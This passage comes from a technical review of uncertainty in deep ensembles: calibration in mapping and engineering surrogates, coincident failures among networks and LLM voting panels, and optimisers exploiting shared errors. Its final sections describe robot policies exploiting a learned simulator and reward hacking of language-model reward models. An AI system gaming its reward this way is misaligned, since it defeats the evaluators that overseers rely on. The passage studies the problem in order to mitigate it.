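Some of the under-dispersion on rivers comes from noise, which a full deep ensemble could represent. Young and Keshav (2026) tested such an ensemble on vegetation mapping in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*. GEDI, an orbiting laser instrument, provides estimates of above-ground vegetation mass in patches about 25 metres wide, with gaps between them. The models have to fill in the gaps from other satellite data.

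Young and Keshav propose an attentive neural process, a network that predicts a mean and a variance from the satellite data at a location and from GEDI's estimates nearby. They compared it with several common methods, including a random forest, used here as a spread-only ensemble, and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting also combines decision trees, but it learned to predict the limits of the interval directly. The table gives results for a region of Colombian rainforest and cleared land.

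| Method | Standard deviation of z-scores | Within 1 stated standard deviation | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Gaussian | 1.00 | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Attentive neural process | 1.00 | 79.1% | 98.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.41 | 65.2% | 95.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.14 | 26.1% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 6.96 | 19.1% | 59.8% |

Young and Keshav found that the full deep ensemble's z-scores had a better standard deviation than those of the random forest or dropout, but that the ensemble was still overconfident compared with the neural process. They conclude that learning the variance helps. They say the gap remains because each member predicts its variance from the target location alone, while the neural process can also use how much nearby measurements vary. Two places may look alike from space even though the forest around one is much more uneven.

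This only loosely supports the 2017 recipe over spread alone, because a random forest differs from a deep ensemble in more than the missing variance. The forest's results also depend on its settings. With 1,000 deep trees, the standard deviation of its z-scores fell to 1.65.

Even for the neural process, about 2% of errors exceed three stated standard deviations, roughly seven times the share for a Gaussian. Its intervals for ordinary cases are too wide, and the two faults offset each other in the overall standard deviation of 1.00. Young and Keshav also removed all values above 500 tonnes per hectare, less than 1% of the data, as probable artefacts, so their results can't show how any of the methods would perform on the densest forests.

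### A simulated crash

In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained networks as surrogates, or replacements, for a simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The thicknesses of two steel parts vary between simulations, and the networks predict the movement of 13,882 points on the beam at 101 moments during the crash. Chavare used 85 simulations for training and five for testing.

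Nine of the ten networks in the spread-only ensemble had average test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. The tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.69%, but Chavare kept it, reasoning that such accidents are part of the method. The alternative, Monte Carlo dropout with dropout rates learned during training, had an error of 4.50%.

For one point on the front of the beam, Chavare drew a band of two standard deviations either side of the prediction, which should contain about 95% of the true positions. The dropout bands contained all of them in every run. The ensemble's bands did much worse:

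| Test run | Thickness of first part (mm) | Coverage of ensemble band | Width of ensemble band (mm) | Width of dropout band (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.70 | 5% | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| 37 | 2.00 | 6% | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| 83 | 2.62 | 65% | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| 33 | 2.77 | 67% | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 67% | 11.1 | 12.6 |

In the first two runs, nine networks agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. Chavare attributes this to a smooth problem with only two inputs, for which nearly every training run produces the same function and the same bias. Coverage doesn't measure how far outside the band the true position was, so these runs show overconfidence but not necessarily a tail failure.

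The last three designs are outside the range of 1.4 to 2.6 mm that Chavare gives for the thickness of the first part. The ensemble gave wider bands there, mainly because of the tenth network. If nine networks agree exactly and one differs from them by $d$, the standard deviation is $0.3d$ and the band is $1.2d$ wide. One network that differs from the rest by 9 mm therefore produces a band of 11 mm, which doesn't include that network's own prediction. Had the tenth network trained normally, coverage on these runs would probably have been much lower.

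The result for dropout is also limited evidence. The 101 positions in a run form one smooth curve, so there are effectively only five test cases, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The dropout bands had similar widths in every run, and the narrowest was in the run with the median error, so a fixed band of 14 mm might have worked just as well.

A learned variance might have helped here, because the nine good networks had errors of 2.2% to 2.3% on the training data, almost as large as on the test data. Most of the shared bias was therefore already visible during training, and a variance output could have learned its approximate size. Conditions were less favourable in the chemistry tests with MACE, where the training errors shrank far below the errors on new structures.

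### Car aerodynamics

A larger engineering test produced nearly the opposite ranking. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) used the same type of network as Chavare to predict air pressure and friction over car surfaces. They trained on 3,252 fastbacks (cars with a sloping rear) and tested on 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (cars with a separate boot) and 100 estate cars.

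Their ensemble had five members and again measured uncertainty only by the spread of the members' predictions. They compared it with dropout and with a network that has a Gaussian process as its last layer and also learns a variance for the remaining errors. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals before and after they multiplied the uncertainties by constants fitted on a further 100 fastbacks.

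| Method | Fastbacks, raw | Fastbacks, rescaled | Estates, raw | Estates, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 68.1% | 95.4% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 48.2% | 92.9% |
| Gaussian process with learned variance | 90.0% | 94.9% | 85.5% | 91.1% |

Before rescaling, the ensemble was overconfident, but less so than dropout. The two studies used different settings to control the learned dropout rates, which may partly explain why dropout gave wide bands for the bumper and narrow ones for the cars. Chavare's result is therefore weak evidence that dropout is generally safer.

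The ensemble's low coverage is partly due to its small size. Even if the true value were distributed like a sixth network's prediction, it would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean of five predictions only about 85% of the time, because five predictions often happen to lie close together. The further drop to 68% needs another explanation, such as errors that the networks share.

After rescaling, the ensemble did better than the other two methods on the new body styles. Its root mean squared z-score on estate cars was 1.06, compared with 1.13 for dropout and 1.34 for the Gaussian process. It was also the best at identifying estates as unfamiliar, giving a random estate a higher average uncertainty than a random fastback 88% of the time. For notchbacks, which resemble fastbacks more closely, the figure was 56%, hardly better than chance.

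The spread still increased too little when the shape changed. The ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger on estates than on fastbacks, but its spread in pressure was only 11% larger. Coverage and z-scores hardly changed, probably because much of the extra error occurred where the spread was already large. Both are also averaged over four outputs, only one of which is pressure.

Engineers usually care more about a single number, such as the car's drag, than about the pressure at each point. Adding up the uncertainties at each point as if the errors were independent makes the uncertainty in drag far too small, because errors at neighbouring points tend to have the same sign. With an ensemble, engineers can simply calculate the drag separately from each network's prediction and take the standard deviation of the results. This gave an uncertainty 15 to 22 times as large as adding up the points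 did. Even so, none of the methods' drag uncertainties had a consistent relationship with the actual drag errors. Tangsali and colleagues point out that part of the error is the same for every car, and that no uncertainty that varies from car to car can rank that part.

They also tested the Gaussian process, without an ensemble, on airflow around wings. Its root mean squared z-score was 1.09 at familiar wing angles but 4.66 at angles outside the training range, even after rescaling on the familiar ones. A learned variance can thus be about right on familiar inputs and far too small outside them, as it was for MACE at higher energies.

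### What different seeds leave out

The river and engineering ensembles varied only the random seed, so their spread leaves out the uncertainty from having one particular training set. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (Yen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured that missing uncertainty by training about 46,000 networks. Neural operators are networks whose input and output are whole functions, for example the forces on an object and the resulting movement at every point. The problems had known exact solutions, so every error was due to the networks and their training.

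In the first problem, the input was a polynomial $u(x)$, and the network had to produce $0.5\,u'(x) + 2u(x)^2$. Yen and colleagues created 50 training sets of 250 functions each and trained 15 networks with different starting parameters on every set. They did this for four architectures and several numbers of output points.

With enough output points, the 15 networks from one training set gave a good estimate of such networks' average accuracy. Starting parameters often accounted for more of the variation in average error than the choice of training set did. In the second problem, an equation used to model how two phases of a material separate, starting parameters explained over 80% of this variation for Fourier neural operators trained on regular grids. This agrees with Jain and Bates's result for classification.

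Results differed for predictions of single functions. For each test function, the researchers found the error level that 80% of the 15 networks stayed below, and compared it with the same level for all 750 networks from the 50 training sets. The table shows how often the two values differed substantially with 125 output points.

| Architecture | Differed by more than 10% | Differed by more than 30% |
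|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% of functions | 16% |
| DeepONet with polynomial units | 65% | 15% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% | 2% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11% | 0.3% |

A training set may contain functions very similar to one test function and none similar to another. All 15 networks then do well on the first and badly on the second, and changing the seed has little effect. The differences mattered least for the Fourier and kernel operators, whose errors were small anyway. Results for single functions were better overall on the second problem, but some DeepONet ensembles severely underestimated the error at the finest resolution.

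Yen and colleagues calculated each network's error from the exact solutions, so their experiment did not test uncertainty estimates. It does suggest that members trained on different samples of data would add information about single predictions that more members differing only in their random seeds would not.

### Weather and perturbed starting conditions

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in measuring today's weather can become a large one within days. Weather forecasters have long estimated this uncertainty by running the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. An ensemble of networks can vary the starting conditions, the networks, or both.

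*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) describes an ensemble that varies both the networks and the starting conditions. Its 29 networks, trained on weather data from 1979 to 2015, each predict the weather six hours ahead on a quarter-degree grid. Each network then takes its own prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The starting conditions differ by "bred vectors". To make these, forecasters add a small random disturbance, run the forecast with and without it, shrink the difference back to a small size, and repeat the process with that difference as the new disturbance. After several rounds, mostly the fast-growing disturbances remain.

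In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran this system with 7,424 members for every day of summer 2023, using 256 starting conditions for each of the 29 networks. Using more starting conditions than networks makes sense because training one more network takes 16 hours on 256 graphics processors, whereas one more ten-day forecast takes about 40 seconds on a single processor.

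They report that the ensemble is comparable to operational forecasting systems in tests of physical realism. They also report that the huge version has better uncertainty estimates for extreme weather, contains events four standard deviations from the ensemble mean, and makes the real weather less likely to fall outside the range of all the forecasts.

Some of these gains follow from size alone. A sample of 7,424 draws from a Gaussian has about a 37% chance of containing a value more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 0.3% for 50 draws. If the real weather behaves like one more member, it falls outside the range of $M$ members with probability $2/(M+1)$, which is 3.9% for 50 members and 0.03% for 7,424. More members make it possible to study rare events that a small ensemble would not contain, but they do not ensure that the networks produce those events with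 the right frequency or strength. The additional members come from the same 29 networks, so they have any errors that those networks share.

The results combine the two sources of variation, so they can't be credited to the use of different networks. Each forecast's total variance splits in the same way as the disagreement in Kirsch's grouped ensembles, into the variance between the networks' average forecasts and the average variance within a network. The second part comes from the starting conditions and would remain if all 29 networks were identical. Suppose forecasts of tomorrow's temperature have a variance of 9 within each network, and the networks' averages have a variance of 1. The total standard deviation is 3.16, and it would still be 3 if the networks were identical. The spread of a weather ensemble can therefore be about the right size even if its networks disagree far too little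 to reflect their own errors. One could test for this by starting all 29 networks from the same conditions and comparing their disagreement with the error that remains when the starting conditions are as accurate as possible. Too little disagreement among the networks would be hardest to notice in the total spread of forecasts several days ahead, when small differences in the starting conditions have had time to grow.

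## When every network gives the same wrong answer

The most serious tail failure for a classifier ensemble occurs when every network gives the same wrong class a high probability. This is the counterpart of a shared bias in regression, and how often it happens depends on whether the networks make their mistakes on the same inputs.

### A model of failing together

Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program independently and letting the programs vote, hoping they would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the probability of joint failure in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The mathematics also applies to networks trained from different seeds.

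Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a network trained from a random seed is wrong on input $x$. For any one input, the failures of $M$ networks are independent, because their seeds are. All of them therefore fail with probability $q(x)^M$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{all } M \text{ fail}) = \mathbb{E}\left[q(x)^M\right] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}[q(x)]\right)^M.$$

The right-hand side is the average error rate multiplied by itself $M$ times, which would be the answer if failures were independent across the whole test set. The inequality is Jensen's again, this time for a curve that bends upwards. For two networks, the difference between the two sides is the variance of $q$:

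$$\mathbb{E}[q^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(q).$$

Failures are therefore independent overall only if nearly all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and it is clearly false for photographs, because some are much harder to classify than others.

The table compares two invented cases. In the first, a network has a 1% chance of getting any given input wrong. In the second, a network has a 90% chance of error on 1% of inputs and almost never gets the rest wrong, so the average error rate is 0.9%.

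| Networks | All wrong, errors spread evenly | All wrong, errors concentrated | Majority wrong, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.73% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.59% | 0.99% |
| 11 | 1 in $10^{22}$ | 0.31% | 1.00% |
| 21 | 1 in $10^{42}$ | 0.11% | 1.00% |

Testing single networks would hardly distinguish the two cases, because a single network's error rate is almost the same in both. But five networks all fail together about 59 million times as often in the second case as in the first.

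The last column shows that voting makes the second case slightly worse. On the difficult inputs, only an occasional network gives the right answer, and the others outvote it. Eckhardt and Lee prove that, as the number of voters grows, the majority ends up wrong on every input with $q(x)$ above one half.

Voting can also help less than expected when no input is that difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100, while the assumption of independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

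For a tail failure, the networks must also choose the same wrong class and be confident about it. The model can include both conditions. Let $c_k(x)$ be the probability that a randomly trained network gives the wrong class $k$ a probability of at least 0.99. The chance of a unanimous, confident error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c_k(x)^M\right],$$

where the sum covers the wrong classes. As $M$ grows, every term with $c_k(x)$ below 1 shrinks towards zero. What remains is the share of inputs on which practically every training run would produce the same confident mistake.

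Even if a few networks disagree, the ensemble may not give a useful warning. Suppose that 19 of 21 networks give a wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01. The average is about 0.90, so a user who acts on any prediction with a probability above 0.8 would act on this one.

*Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) gives one reason why nearly every training run might misclassify the same input. If a network is not flexible enough to learn that a small region belongs to a different class from its surroundings, it will confidently misclassify that region whatever its random seed. The paper's method therefore stops adding predictions once the confidence is high enough, which worked well on all the datasets tested. This result supports the claim that extra predictions rarely improve accuracy on confident cases, but the explanation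 for the shared errors rests on a schematic drawing.

Modern networks can fit every training example, so their shared mistakes are more likely to come from the data than from a lack of flexibility. The training examples may not cover the input, or the input may closely resemble the wrong class. Sometimes an apparent mistake is a correct prediction scored against a wrong test label.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

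An experiment with human programmers showed the same effect soon afterwards. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

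Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of these, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests. The difference is roughly 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

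About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. A shared background at one university was not the reason, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Several programmers, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. However, programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same tests. Four programs shared a mistake in comparing angles, and it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

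Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and do not claim that voting is useless. But their experiment shows that programmers can work independently and still write programs whose failures are not independent. Networks in a deep ensemble have more in common than these programmers did, because they share an architecture, a training method and training examples as well as the task.

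### How often networks repeat each other's mistakes

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) measures how often two image classifiers make the same mistake. Its "average wrong agreement" is the share of comparisons, across all pairs of networks and all test images, in which both networks predict the same wrong class. This estimates $\mathbb{E}[\sum_k q_k(x)^2]$, where $q_k(x)$ is the probability that a random network predicts the wrong class $k$.

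The researchers trained networks on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 25,000 photographs. Some ensembles consisted of networks that started from different random parameters. The others consisted of networks from a single basin of the loss landscape. To make these, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting point on different halves of the data, then mixed the copies' parameters in various proportions.

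| Network | Wrong agreement, different seeds | Wrong agreement, same basin | Ensemble accuracy, different seeds | Ensemble accuracy, same basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 22 layers | 10.5% | 19.7% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| VGG, 11 layers | 11.2% | 19.6% | 78.0% | 72.9% |
| One hidden layer | 18.5% | 24.5% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

For the two deeper architectures, using different seeds nearly halves how often the networks agree on a wrong answer. This fits the finding of Fort and colleagues that networks in separate basins make more varied predictions. Some of the reduction may reflect higher accuracy, since more accurate networks make fewer mistakes that could coincide.

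Even networks with different seeds make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a single ResNet is wrong on 25% of the images, slightly more than the ensemble's 22%. If two networks erred independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would make the same mistake on about 0.7% of the images. The measured rate is 10.5%, fifteen times as high.

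This measure compares networks in pairs, but it also sets limits on how often a larger ensemble is unanimously wrong. Let $e$ be a single network's error rate and $w$ the wrong agreement. If we pick one network's mistake at random, the average chance that another network repeats it is $w/e$. By Jensen's inequality, the average chance that $M-1$ others all repeat it is at least $(w/e)^{M-1}$. It follows that

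$$e\left(\frac{w}{e}\right)^{M-1} \;\le\; P(\text{same wrong class from all } M) \;\le\; w.$$

With $e = 0.25$ and $w = 0.105$, a second ResNet repeats 42% of the first one's mistakes, and five networks all give the same wrong class on 0.8% to 10.5% of the images. The share is 0.8% if all mistakes are equally likely to recur, and 10.5% if some always recur and the rest never do. The true figure is probably between the two, because some images are much more misleading than others.

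These figures don't account for confidence, so they include images on which all the networks had low confidence. Researchers seldom report how often every member gives the same wrong class with high confidence, which is more relevant. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, for example, did not count unanimous errors in their test with digits and letters.

In the bacteria experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, an ensemble of ten networks was wrong in more than 35% of the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.9. For ten probabilities to average at least 0.9, at most one can be below 0.5, so in each of these errors at least nine networks gave the same wrong class a probability of at least 0.5. Every possible answer was wrong for the unknown bacteria, but the networks could still have disagreed about which one to give.

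### Why different models might help

If networks with different seeds fail on the same inputs, it seems sensible to combine different kinds of network. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods. If $q_A(x)$ and $q_B(x)$ are the failure probabilities for methods $A$ and $B$, one program of each kind will fail together with probability

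$$\mathbb{E}[q_A q_B] = \mathbb{E}[q_A]\,\mathbb{E}[q_B] + \text{Cov}(q_A, q_B).$$

With a single method, the covariance becomes a variance and can't be negative, but with two methods it can be. If $A$ fails only on photographs taken at night and $B$ only on photographs taken in fog, they can fail together only on photographs taken on foggy nights. Since $q_A q_B$ is never larger than the average of $q_A^2$ and $q_B^2$, a mixed pair fails together no more often than an $A$ pair and a $B$ pair do on average.

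Combining two different methods helps more when they find different inputs difficult. If both find the same 1% of inputs difficult and each independently fails on 90% of them, a mixed pair fails together on 0.81% of inputs, as often as two networks of the same kind.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a small study of detectors for AI-generated images, supports the idea that architecture matters. It combined five scores from three detectors. One detector supplied three of the scores, from separately trained versions of the same architecture. Two of these versions were the least diverse pair in the system, while different architectures made more independent errors. Despite the mix of architectures, the combined system did no better than its best member on 2,000 pictures of faces until the researchers used similar pictures to refit the rule for combining the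 scores.

### Panels of language models

Panels of different large language models that vote on an answer provide larger tests of this kind. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, the models in the panels below differ in architecture, size and training data, so their results don't measure how often networks with different seeds agree on an error. They test whether those additional differences are enough to prevent unanimous mistakes.

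Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and formed four panels of three models. When the models had only the question and the options, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. The 34 models had an average error rate of 26.5%. If three models with that error rate made errors independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often.

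In another condition, the models also received text retrieved from a radiology website. The table shows two panels whose members came from different developers.

| Panel | Vote wrong, question only | All three gave the same wrong answer | Vote wrong, with retrieved text | All three gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized models | 13.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Large models | 14.5% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% |

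With the retrieved text, the large models' vote was slightly more accurate, but unanimous errors rose from 7% to 9% of the 200 questions. That is only four more questions, so the increase could be chance. All the models received the same text for each question, so a misleading passage could push them towards the same mistake.

Difficulty varied greatly between questions, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts joint failure under this condition. Without additional text, the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient 12% of the time on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models did so. These questions made up 7.5% of the test but at least a third of these errors.

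The models' confidence also gave little warning. Wind and colleagues measured it by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking how consistent its answers were. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for the potentially harmful ones.

Better information reduced unanimous errors more than voting did. When the models received a short explanation that supported the right answer, with one distracting sentence added, unanimous errors fell to 2% in both panels in the table. Clinicians who knew the right answers wrote the explanations, so this is a best case that no ordinary search system would match.

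Models in a larger panel, tested on a different subject, also shared many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

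The majority vote was about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help because the models fail together. The vote was less accurate than the best model partly because it gave equal weight to the weakest, which had an accuracy of 57.7%. The members of a deep ensemble are all built and trained the same way and usually have similar accuracy, so the average member is the more relevant comparison.

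At least one model in the panel was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is no evidence for their claim that the panel collectively "knows" almost every answer. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

All 15 models were wrong on five questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about once in three billion questions. But three of the five were not fair tests. One depended on a document that the models did not receive, another was ambiguous, and the third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The right answer to the other two was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a specific option instead.

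## When an optimiser searches for the ensemble's errors

Someone who applies a network to ordinary inputs might meet a severe error only once in a thousand predictions. Such errors can come up far more often when an optimiser uses the predictions to choose the inputs. An optimiser searches for the option with the highest predicted value, such as the strongest alloy or the answer that people will like best. A prediction can be high because the option is good or because the network overestimates it, and the search favours both. Underestimates do less harm, because the optimiser usually passes over those options.

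### A thousand options worth nothing

Suppose an optimiser chooses among 1,000 options whose true value is 0, and each network's prediction for each option has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of one network's 1,000 predictions is about 3.2 on average, so the optimiser picks an option whose value is overestimated by about 3.2. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.45 and the overestimate to about 1.4. An ensemble is therefore a good defence against independent errors.

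Now suppose every network also overestimates the same option by 4. With one network, the optimiser chooses this option 76% of the time; otherwise, noise makes another option look better. With five networks, it chooses this option almost every time, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shared error. The ensemble barely reduces the average overestimate of the chosen option, from 4.1 with one network to 4.0 with five.

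A test on all 1,000 options would barely reveal this. Across the full set, the correlation between two networks' errors is only 0.016, so the errors look almost independent.

There are two usual defences. One subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average prediction, and the other uses the prediction of the least optimistic member:

$$\text{penalised score} = \mu_*(x) - \lambda V(x), \qquad \text{worst-member score} = \min_m \mu_m(x)$$

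As before, $V$ is the spread. The user chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$. Some versions subtract the standard deviation $\sqrt{V}$ instead of the variance $V$. The table applies these rules to the example, with a penalty of one standard deviation.

| Rule | Average score of the best ordinary option | Average score of the flawed option | How often the optimiser chooses the flawed option |
|---|---|---|---|
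| One network | 3.2 | 4.0 | 76% |
| Mean of five | 1.4 | 4.0 | Almost always |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.9 | 3.2 | Almost always |
| Lowest of five | 0.8 | 2.8 | Over 99% |

The networks disagree no more about the flawed option than about the others, so neither defence singles it out. A disagreement penalty large enough to outweigh the predicted values would change the choice, but the optimiser would then pick whichever option the networks happened to agree on most.

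Both defences work well when only some members are wrong. If one of the five networks overestimates an option by 10 and the other four are right, the option's mean is about 2, which is usually enough to win if options are ranked by mean alone. But its standard deviation is about 4, so subtracting that gives a penalised score of about −2, and its lowest prediction is no better than an ordinary option's. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), on training language models, describes an optimiser that quickly finds responses that only some members of an ensemble overestimate.

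*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states the assumption behind such penalties, that the error is no larger than some function of the uncertainty. This assumption fails for the shared overestimate of 4.

### Searching through more options

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how the damage grows with the number of options $K$. Let $v$ be the variance of the ensemble's averaged error. If extreme errors are no more common than in a Gaussian with that variance, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most

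$$\sqrt{2v \ln K},$$

apart from any error that is the same for every option and so doesn't affect the choice. For 1,000 options and $v = 1$ the limit is 3.7, a little above the 3.2 in the example. It grows slowly, by 41% when the search goes from a thousand options to a million. Five networks with independent errors bring it down to 1.7, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 2.9.

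The condition about extreme errors matters here because the flawed option raises the variance of the five-network average only from 0.200 to 0.216. With a variance of 0.216, the formula still predicts an overestimate of 1.7, but the actual overestimate is 4.0. Afrin and Shihab therefore don't present their covariance calculation as a guarantee about extreme errors.

They also prove that the networks' predictions alone can't reveal a shared error, so detecting one requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its noise enters every network's calculated error and looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other, so that the noise cancels out of the calculation on average.

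### A learned simulator for a walking robot

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The policy is therefore an optimiser, and if it trains inside a neural network that simulates the world, it can collect reward by exploiting the network's errors. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, is such a network for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. It predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands, 50 times per simulated second, and policies train on 100 predicted steps at a time. A follow-up, RWM-U, has five ensemble members and subtracts the standard deviation of their predictions from the reward, to keep the policy away from states unlike those in the model's training data.

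Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared the released RWM-U model's predictions with ten recorded walks of 20 seconds each. One step ahead, the mean squared error was 174 times the value implied by the spread (95% interval 82 to 255), so typical errors were about 13 times larger than the spread implied. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of true values fell within one stated standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian.

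These figures don't describe a standard deep ensemble. The five members share most of the network and differ only in small output sections, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to those of every other member. Each member does predict a variance, but the loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted Gaussian. Its expected value is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is always lowest when $\sigma$ is zero. The predicted standard deviations had duly shrunk to about 1/1,800 of the error, and RWM-U's penalty does not use them anyway. In effect, this is a spread-only ensemble with shared layers.

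Singh separated two causes of the small spread. The shared network limits what the members can disagree about. The released code also reduces the spread in long forecasts, because after each step it averages the five predictions and gives that average to every member as the next input. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only one step of disagreement, while the error has accumulated over all 100. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

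Singh also measured the effect of sharing by training new ensembles, some with a shared network and some with five independent networks. The table gives the results. In the last column, each member continued from its own predictions.

| Ensemble | Test runs | One-step squared error, relative to what the spread implied | Coverage at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 174 | 33% |
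| Five members, shared network | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Five independent networks | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Five members, shared network | 20 | Not measured | 42% |
| Three independent networks | 20 | Not measured | 48% |

With the released forecasting method, independent networks improved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of about two (2.0 on the four runs and 1.8 on the 20). Some of this gain may come from size, because the five independent networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. They were still overconfident, but at one step their typical errors were only about 1.6 times what the spread implied. The factor of 174 therefore describes one released model, whose training data nobody has documented, and is weak evidence about deep ensembles in general.

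The spread ranked errors well. On the released model, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, and it did better than counting the steps. A penalty can work with a spread that is too small by a constant factor, because the user can increase $\lambda$. But to bring coverage to 68%, the spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. A penalty weight that is right for the first step is therefore nearly five times too small at the hundredth.

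### What the policies did

The first audit trained no policies. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, did so and tested them in a separate physics model of the robot. Three of the simulators were single networks that Singh had rebuilt from the published descriptions. They predicted recorded motion accurately, and policies trained in them earned predicted rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released model. In the physics model, however, the policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, and the policy from the released model fell in only 10%. (Two policies from the released model fell in 37% of episodes in a later test.)

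The recordings contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had learned almost nothing about them, and at most 0.2% of the policies' practice episodes ended in a fall. The policies had also moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the robot's original controller. Like the optimiser in the example of the 1,000 options, the policies had found a region where the simulator overestimated their performance.

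A disagreement penalty did not solve the problem. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five members trained on the same recordings, then used it to train two policies with the penalty. One stood still and the other fell in every episode. In another simulator, trained on 6 million steps from the physics model, the members disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to end each practice episode immediately, so the episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes part of this failure to two mistakes in how the simulator was trained.

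These experiments don't show how much harm a badly sized spread does by itself. The released model had by far the worst one-step ratio in the first audit, yet policies trained in it could walk. This was probably partly because it had learned from about 750 times as much data as the rebuilt simulators. The physics model was also Singh's own, and nobody tested these policies on a real robot.

### Reward models for language models

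Companies and researchers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. They train the reward model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. They can then generate many responses with the language model and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling, or use reinforcement learning to change the language model's parameters and raise the predicted reward. Both methods may find responses that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

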